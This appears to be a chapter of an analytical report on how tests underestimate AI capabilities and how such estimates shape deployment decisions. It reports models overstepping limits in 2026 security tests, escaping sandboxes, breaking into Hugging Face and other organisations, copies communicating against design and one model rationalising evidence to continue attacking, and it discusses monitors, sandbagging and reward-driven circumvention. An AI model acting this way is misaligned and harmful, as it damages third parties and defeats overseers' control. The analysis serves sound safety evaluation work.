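A 61-point gain on MultiArith is hard to compare with, say, a 10-point gain on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on a common scale. They asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement without the new technique. If the model used $C$ and matching the improvement would take $C'$, then

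$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

On some mathematics problems, prompting the 62-billion-weight version of PaLM to reason step by step improved its results more than increasing its size to 540 billion weights did. Google trained both sizes on 780 billion tokens, so the training computation was roughly proportional to the number of weights. On these problems, prompting therefore improved results at least as much as multiplying the training computation by $540/62$, or about 9.

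When no larger model directly matches the score a technique achieves, researchers estimate from a trend how much more computation would match it. Suppose that 200 times as much computation raises a score by 20 points, and a new technique raises it by 8. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, the technique improves the score as much as $200^{8/20}$, or about 8, times the computation would. The researchers used this calculation for a technique in which people checked each step of a model's reasoning, rather than just the final answer, to train a second model that picks the best solution.

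Their survey covers tools, prompts, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. A few of the results show how much the costs vary:

| Technique | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
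| Fine-tuning a model on programming puzzles it wrote and solved itself | More than 22 on programming | About 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Running GPT-3.5 in a harness that tests and revises its programs | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Generating a million candidate programs instead of a thousand | More than 100 on programming | None | 1,000 times |

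Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. They estimated that the computation to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so fine-tuning at 0.1 per cent of that would cost about $50,000. Many people who could not afford to train such a model could afford to improve it, if they had access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service.

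These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen tests on which their techniques did especially well. PaLM's largest version had too little training data for its size, which inflates the gain of 9, and a check on newer models found smaller gains. A figure can also be high only because extra training hardly helps on a particular test. Extending the trend for Minerva, the Google model whose mathematics score surprised forecasters, gives a gain of 1.2 million, which is too large to take literally. The measure is meaningless for tasks that a plain model can't do at all, such as running a chemistry experiment through a robot.

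Multiplying the gains from different techniques together may overstate their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining several techniques on the same task, but they had too little data to measure them. Their survey is good evidence that a test without these techniques will underestimate a model's abilities, but much weaker evidence of how large the underestimate will be.

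### The same model in two harnesses

A more recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which by OpenAI's account had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored just 7.8 per cent.

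OpenAI traced much of the problem to the harness, which deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With this version, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3, and produced a sixth as many tokens.

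OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the organisation that runs the test then found a similar effect itself. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

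| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the other harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest setting. Its best result cost 18,817 dollars, compared with 26,098 dollars for the best Standard result. A tester who had only the Standard results would see shrinking gains from extra reasoning and might conclude that the model's limit was a little above 60 per cent.

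Which score to use depends on the purpose. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison between the models is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement. But someone who wants to know what Astra can do on these games should use 99.9, because any customer could turn on the same features.

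OpenAI was already using both features in its own products, so outsiders were more likely than the company to underestimate its models. Even so, OpenAI had to investigate to explain Sol's score, and a developer with less experience of its own harness might have accepted the score as accurate. The effect also occurs outside puzzle games. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, the testing organisation, that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks for agents.

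### Time horizons and the top of the scale

A test can also hide an ability because it has too few hard questions. METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, now has this problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

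METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to length. In a simple form, the probability of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off with length. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 0.8, the model completes 80 per cent of tasks that take about 21 minutes. The curve is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

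On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. METR (2026), which describes the suite's enlargement, counted 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. If all 31 took 12 hours and a model completed 70 per cent of them, the formula with $\beta=0.8$ would put its horizon at about 35 hours. With so few tasks, chance could easily move the success rate by 8 percentage points either way, so the estimate could be anything from 22 to 58 hours. If a model completes every task, its estimated horizon has no upper limit.

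Estimates of a model's abilities can be too high as well as too low. METR can only estimate how long its tasks take people, and errors in those times tend to raise the 50 per cent horizons of the most capable models. METR (2026) suggested that correcting for these errors could reduce those horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

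A model's time horizon for software tasks can't be used as a general one either. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of the models' poor vision. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A company that released a model because it was weak in one area could badly misjudge its ability in another.

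### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Better prompts and harnesses don't change a model's weights, so any ability they reveal must depend on something the model already had. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, and researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. The answer affects how well a developer can estimate a model's limits before this training.

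The dispute is mainly about training in which a program checks the answers, as it can in mathematics and programming. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared trained models with their base models by letting each make up to hundreds of attempts at every problem. The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If its success rate on problem $i$ is $p_i$, then on average over $n$ problems

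$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's score on single attempts while reducing the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. In an invented example, a base model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem in one half of a set, and a 2 per cent chance in the other half. Training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to 0.1 per cent. With one attempt per problem, the score rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly all the problems, while the trained model solves only about 61 per cent. Researchers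 call this sharpening, because training concentrates the model's probability on fewer kinds of answer.

The base models could have reached the right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. A base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had given at least one correct line of reasoning. They conclude that the training they studied helps models find solutions they could already reach more efficiently, but adds no fundamentally new ones. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, however, did enable models to solve more problems.

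Smaller experiments since then have found the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training one model with 14 billion weights raised its score by 2.1 points with one attempt, but the base model solved more problems with 64 attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average score with 256 attempts by 0.5 points across five models.

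Cai and colleagues give the formula that explains why a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. The common training method compares the attempts at a problem with one another. If attempt $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, its influence on training is roughly

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero. In each of three rounds, the researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised the score with 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models. It is a substantial gain, but since a teacher supplied part of it, it doesn't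 contradict Yue and colleagues.

The puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues is a more serious challenge, because it gave the model credit for partly correct programs instead of using a teacher. Even after 12,800 failed attempts at the test puzzles, the base model's average success rate could still have been around 0.02 per cent, so training may have strengthened an extremely rare ability. But a developer who tested the base model would have had no practical way of finding that ability. Sun and colleagues think training can either strengthen a rare ability or create a new one, depending on the rewards, the data and the difficulty of the problems.

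Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities by making a model more reliable at each part of a problem until it can solve the whole. In a long task such as the 32-step cyberattack, a modest improvement at each step can turn almost certain failure into frequent success. Whether this is called sharpening or a new ability depends on whether one looks at the steps or the whole task.

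Models don't always learn to combine skills they have separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their scores stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped a model progress from solving chains of two sub-problems to solving chains of three to five, but only if it had already seen some two-part examples. Without those examples, training brought no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill. The paper notes that another group found the opposite.

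Some of the other evidence is less decisive than it looks. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found that training that rewarded correct answers worked much better than training that only sharpened a model's existing preferences, but a model can get better at a task without gaining an ability that it lacked entirely. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes scores over many attempts as the clearest practical measure, but not proof that a model has found new strategies.

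*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved. It cites a proof that a certain family of training methods can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, and rewards for partial success can get training started. According to the survey, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning enabled models to solve some problems that the base model had failed despite many attempts. Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion weights, and the largest companies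 train much bigger models for much longer.

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, a developer can estimate the trained model's limit in advance by giving the base model hundreds of attempts at each task. The trained model should solve little that the base model never solved. If reinforcement learning can create new abilities, the trained model could exceed that estimate, so the developer has to test again after each round of training. Anyone who downloads the weights could also train the model beyond the abilities the developer measured.

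Sharpening alone could still surprise a developer who tests each task only a few times. It can also matter a great deal in a contest. If every failed attack sets off an alarm, a model that finds a working attack once in 200 attempts is of little use to a thief. Once training raises the success rate to 90 per cent, the model is a good tool for the thief, even though it has learned nothing new in Yue and colleagues' sense.

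### How evaluators could know that the gap is small

Evaluators can uncover more of a model's abilities by using the techniques that a skilled user would. METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. After the main test, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish and whether any successes came from cheating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to fine-tune its models for the ability being tested, connect them to the most helpful tools, and match the resources of the people it is worried about. It rates this promise at 75 per cent, partly because the company doesn't specify those resources or the amount of computation it will use for fine-tuning. A model may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, which makes its score an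 even less reliable measure of its limits.

Since some gap will remain, Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model becomes dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* adds that developers should publish their test conditions, so that others know what they did not try. It describes limits on access as a reasonable precaution for a developer that can't predict what others will get out of a model. For models whose weights anyone can download, it recommends thorough elicitation before release, because the developer will have no control afterwards.

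An evaluator would have more reason to think the gap was small if further effort stopped improving the score. But a plateau can mislead if all the effort goes in one direction, as Astra's results in the Standard harness show. Separate teams using different methods would provide a stronger check, and evaluators could estimate how many abilities the teams had missed with a calculation ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 dangerous tasks that a model can do, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every task was equally easy to find, the estimated total is $20\times15/12=25$, of which they have found 23. If only 5 were on both lists, the estimate would be 60, of which they have found 30. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same tasks.

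Evaluators could also test their methods by planting a hidden ability in a model, as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, and asking a team that knows nothing about it to find it. If the team failed, it would have little reason to trust its other negative results. Even if it succeeded, it might still miss abilities that arise in ordinary training, because these could be harder to find than planted ones.

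The most direct evidence would be a record of how far past estimates fell short. For each released model, a developer could compare its pre-release estimate with the best result anyone later achieved on the same tasks. After several models, the developer would know roughly how large a buffer it had needed. But Davidson and colleagues observe that larger models often gain more from new techniques than smaller ones, so a buffer that was large enough for the last model may be too small for the next.

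## Deployment beyond what developers expected

When a company underestimates a model, the harm comes from what the company then lets the model do. Premise 3 of the argument is that developers set a system's access and autonomy by what they believe it can do. In 2026 two companies had to make these decisions about models that had become very good at breaking into computers. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August. That summer both companies disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests.

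### How an estimate becomes a decision

Large developers publish safety policies that set thresholds of ability at which the company must add protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

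OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

A company whose model falls below a threshold can defend its release with an inability argument:

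1. To cause a certain serious harm, a system would need an ability of at least level $T$.
2. This system's ability is below $T$.
3. The system therefore could not cause that harm, even if it or its users tried.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the system is inclined to do or what its users want. If step 2 is true, premise 4 (about ends that compete with people's) no longer matters for that harm. But a test gives only a lower bound on ability, so step 2 may be false even when every test supports it.

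Companies can allow for this with a safety margin, the buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommend. Let $\hat c$ be the measured ability and $b$ the margin. The company relies on the inability argument only if

$$\hat c + b < T$$

This rule lets through a dangerous model, one whose true ability $c$ has reached $T$, only if testers underestimated that ability by more than the margin ($c-\hat c > b$). To prevent this, the margin has to be larger than the gap between what testers got the model to do and the most anyone else will ever get it to do.

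In an invented example, a model is dangerous if users can get it to succeed at 50 per cent of a set of attack tasks, and the company restricts any model that reaches 30 per cent in testing, which leaves a margin of 20 points. Users get an average of 10 points more out of a model than testers did, and this gain is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points. A model that scored just under 30 in testing then has about an 11 per cent chance of being dangerous. For a model just under the threshold, that chance would be 50 per cent with a margin of 10 points and less than 1 per cent with a margin of 30. But a margin of 30 would require the company to restrict every model that scored 20 or more, including many harmless ones.

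Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview assesses whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, which is one of the company's thresholds. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way, so it applied strong safeguards. A higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic argued that the model was not capable enough to cross it, because experts found the model poor at judging which new ideas would work. In one trial, nobody who used the model produced a catastrophe plan free of critical flaws.

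Expert tests of this kind take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model, though automated tests suggested that the two versions had similar abilities. The model had also reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and employees' impressions. Anthropic admits that late in the process it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and that it may have missed others. The argument that the model can't help make new weapons could still be right, but it rests partly on judgement.

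### Access before the estimate is complete

A model can do damage before its release. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its employees on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours testing a model before allowing widespread internal use, to make sure it would not damage internal systems. But the security findings that Anthropic published in April came from about a month of testing, so employees were using the model while the company was still learning how well it could attack computers.

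Training and testing can also put other systems at risk. In reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools while its abilities are still changing. To measure the most a model can do, testers often switch off the filters that protect the public, then give the model tools and a dangerous task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that companies test a model before release because they don't yet know what it can do. Until they do, the main protection is the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the test runs. A developer that relies on a sandbox is making another inability argument, that the model can't get out.

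Releasing a model's weights creates the most lasting risk. The company can't recall the copies, as Meta found with LLaMA. It also can't monitor what people do with them or stop people from training away the model's refusals. An open release therefore has to rely heavily on the argument that the model is unable to cause serious harm, with a safety margin large enough to cover anything that people might later add to the model.

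Open weights also help defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in that July, it used open models of its own, according to OpenAI (2026). This is a good reason to release models whose abilities are well below dangerous levels, but if a developer underestimates a more dangerous model and releases its weights, the mistake is no easier to reverse.

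### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, when a user told it to, could identify unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and build working attacks on them (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

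Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this and that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news report, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own wording does not rule out that some of the programming tasks in the model's training involved security.

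The change from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was very large on some tests and moderate on others. The last two rows of the table come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other rows come from Carlini and colleagues.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, over several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
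| Open-source programs that the model took over completely, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 16 | 22 |
| Complete 32-step attacks in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

A month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at building attacks on its own, so this was accurate, but it was a poor guide to the next model's abilities.

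It isn't clear how much this surprised Anthropic. A company can foresee an ability without training for it, and better programming and reasoning would obviously help a model attack software. Carlini and colleagues don't give an earlier forecast to compare with the result. At most, the company failed to forecast the ability, which it found in its own tests.

Most of the evidence on real software also comes from Anthropic. When it published, more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so the company could not describe them without helping attackers. It published digital fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports so that others can later verify that it had them at the time. It also hired security experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them.

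### The 32-step attack

The AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview in a simulation where a model has to take over a company's entire network. The takeover involves 32 steps, starting with exploring the network, and the institute estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, the institute reported that a later version finished in 6 of 10.

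The step counts suggest a much smaller change from Opus 4.6 than the number of finished attacks does. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability $p$ and that the first failure ends the attempt. The expected number of completed steps is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32}p^i=\frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

An average of 16 steps corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.953, and an average of 22 to about 0.976. A model with a $p$ of 0.953 would finish the whole attack about 22 per cent of the time, so it would have about a 9 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts. These figures are rough because the real steps are not equally hard, and a model can get stuck at the same one every time. But a tester who knew only that Opus 4.6 had never finished the attack would have underestimated how close it was to doing so.

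Ten attempts each are also too few to show that the later version was better. If both versions were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more in over a third of cases.

The simulation is easier than a real attack in some ways, because it has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The result could also understate the model's ability, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and the model was still improving with larger budgets up to that limit. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the part that involved ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial ones.

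### A restriction that no rule required

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limit its use to cybersecurity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Carlini and colleagues explain that the aim was to let defenders fix the most important systems before models with similar abilities became widely available.

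This is good evidence for premise 3, because access clearly depended on Anthropic's estimate of the model's abilities. With a lower estimate, the company would have had much less reason to hold the model back. By the day of the announcement, it had already listed its partners and prepared a programme for them. It could hardly have done this if outsiders had discovered the ability after a public release.

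But Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require the restriction. The policy's thresholds cover risks such as weapons and automated research, and the company judged that catastrophic risks remained low. A less cautious company could have followed the same policy and released the model without the restriction. Policy thresholds are especially likely to omit abilities that nobody planned.

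### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI did have a threshold for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI made the announcement without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous, which has much the same effect as a safety margin. A company that can't rule out an ability can't use step 2 of the inability argument.

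OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new, stricter controls, so some of that work had gone ahead under weaker ones. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI only concluded that week that Astra might qualify, so the earlier work doesn't mean that it broke this rule. A rule based on estimated ability can still give too little protection while the estimate is out of date.

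On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a published test of building attacks from known flaws. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Security experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

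Because OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of serious attacks, it argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The remaining attempts got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI added automated filters and monitoring, and at first limited the most advanced uses to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Such interruptions give a company a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards later.

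Underestimating a model does less harm when a company relies on safeguards than when it relies on the model lacking dangerous abilities, because a company with safeguards has already assumed that the model is dangerous. But OpenAI designed its safeguards to stop the attacks it knew Astra could make, so they might not stop attacks that use a stronger or less familiar ability.

Capability levels also give less warning when models improve quickly. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and moved from High to Critical in about seven months. At that pace, a company that needs six months to prepare its safeguards would have only about a month to spare.

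### What the July disclosures showed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which the company never meant to release, had broken into Hugging Face during one of its security tests. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to measure the models' maximum ability. It thought this was safe because the test ran in what it called a highly isolated environment.

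The models found an unknown flaw in that environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they entered parts of OpenAI's own research network. Many copies of the research model had found a way to communicate, though the company meant them to work separately. By sharing discoveries, they could do much more than any one copy could alone.

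The company had missed earlier signs. An internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July a security team repaired the affected system without understanding what the agents had done, and the tests resumed. OpenAI discovered the agents' activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

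According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had also concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, which it considered riskiest. It now monitors all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, which adds about 20 per cent to the computation those runs use. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they must pause the activity. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

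OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the incident is not a fair test of how well the monitors would detect a new one.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own security tests. It found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests. The models used only basic techniques. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

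A later, wider search of about 481 million records found those three cases and a fourth from January 2026, which the company had first discovered that August. The search found no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another test, in which the UK's institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

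Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. Its security work that spring had focused on its own systems and overlooked the security of tests, especially those run by other companies. It now automatically blocks any model that tries to leave a test, and asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test. It also wants prompts to include an instruction not to use the internet, rather than just a statement that the model has no access.

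### Which mistakes were about ability

OpenAI's sandbox failed partly because the company underestimated what its models could do. It had tested the sandbox and expected it to contain the models, but they found flaws nobody knew about. The company also had not foreseen what many copies could achieve by cooperating. Testing one copy at a time would miss an ability that appears only when copies cooperate.

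In another sense, OpenAI already had the information. It ran the test because it thought the models might be able to find unknown flaws, and Anthropic had reported in April that one of its models could. An internal team knew from late May that agents had reached the internet without permission, but the people who dealt with the system in July did not know how serious this was. The problem began as ignorance about the models, but it had become mainly a failure to supervise them and pass on information.

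The Anthropic cases differ because the developer was wrong about how the environment was configured. The internet connection was already open, so the models didn't have to break out. Nobody underestimated their ability to exploit basic weaknesses, and even a perfect measurement of their skill would not have revealed the open connection.

In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic's audits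 before release had not indicated anything this severe.

That was a mistake about a tendency rather than an ability, so it bears more on premise 4 than on premise 3. The tendency may also be hard to measure. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But in the newer tests, the models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

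Both companies suspect that training made these tendencies worse. OpenAI found that one training run had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions to complete a task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model became willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, though Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause.

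### How reassuring is the record?

Developers noticed the large unplanned abilities of 2026 before public release. Anthropic discovered what Mythos Preview could do before any general release and limited access to it, and OpenAI did the same with Astra's most advanced uses. Both accepted delays and lost business. In the incidents that the companies disclosed in July, the models were running without the filters that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems around a test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. On this evidence, the companies' estimates for public release were much better than their arrangements for internal use.

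However, two successes can't show that testing is reliable. A company that caught only 70 per cent of dangerous abilities before release would still catch both of two about half the time. The record is also biased, because an ability that testers missed would not appear in it until somebody found it later. Testers have already missed a less dangerous ability, Astra's skill at writing neural networks, which outsiders reported two months after Astra's release. Anthropic also admitted that it nearly underestimated Mythos Preview, in one of the most thorough assessments that any company has published.

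The Hugging Face attack also surprised people who study these systems closely. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the independent investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", though that last part is only a guess. If an expert investigating the case was surprised by what agents had done, a company that relies on experts to imagine what its next model might do should expect to miss things.

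Restricting a model also doesn't stop other developers from developing the same ability. If general progress in programming and reasoning was enough to produce it in Mythos Preview, other companies should expect it in their models whether they want it or not. OpenAI expects many models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

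## From an underestimated system to one that outcompetes people

The models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 gained no lasting advantage over anyone. People would lose out permanently only if a system or its users pursued goals that compete with other people's (premise 4), and those people noticed too late to restore their position (premise 5). How likely this is depends on how much control greater ability brings, and how quickly.

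People can lose to a more capable system in several ways. In economic displacement, employers and customers prefer the system to the people who used to do the work. The displaced workers keep their votes and legal rights, and a government can tax the winners to support them. In a strategic defeat, a system or the group that controls it can override everyone else, by force or by controlling something others need. People can also lose influence more slowly. They may stay safe and even get richer, while what they want makes less and less difference to what companies, governments and armies do.

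AI systems can displace workers without surprising anyone, because employers often replace people with machines whose abilities they know well. But an AI system would probably need a large surprise to defeat people strategically, since armies, banks and power companies prepare for the attacks they expect.

### Why greater ability might bring control

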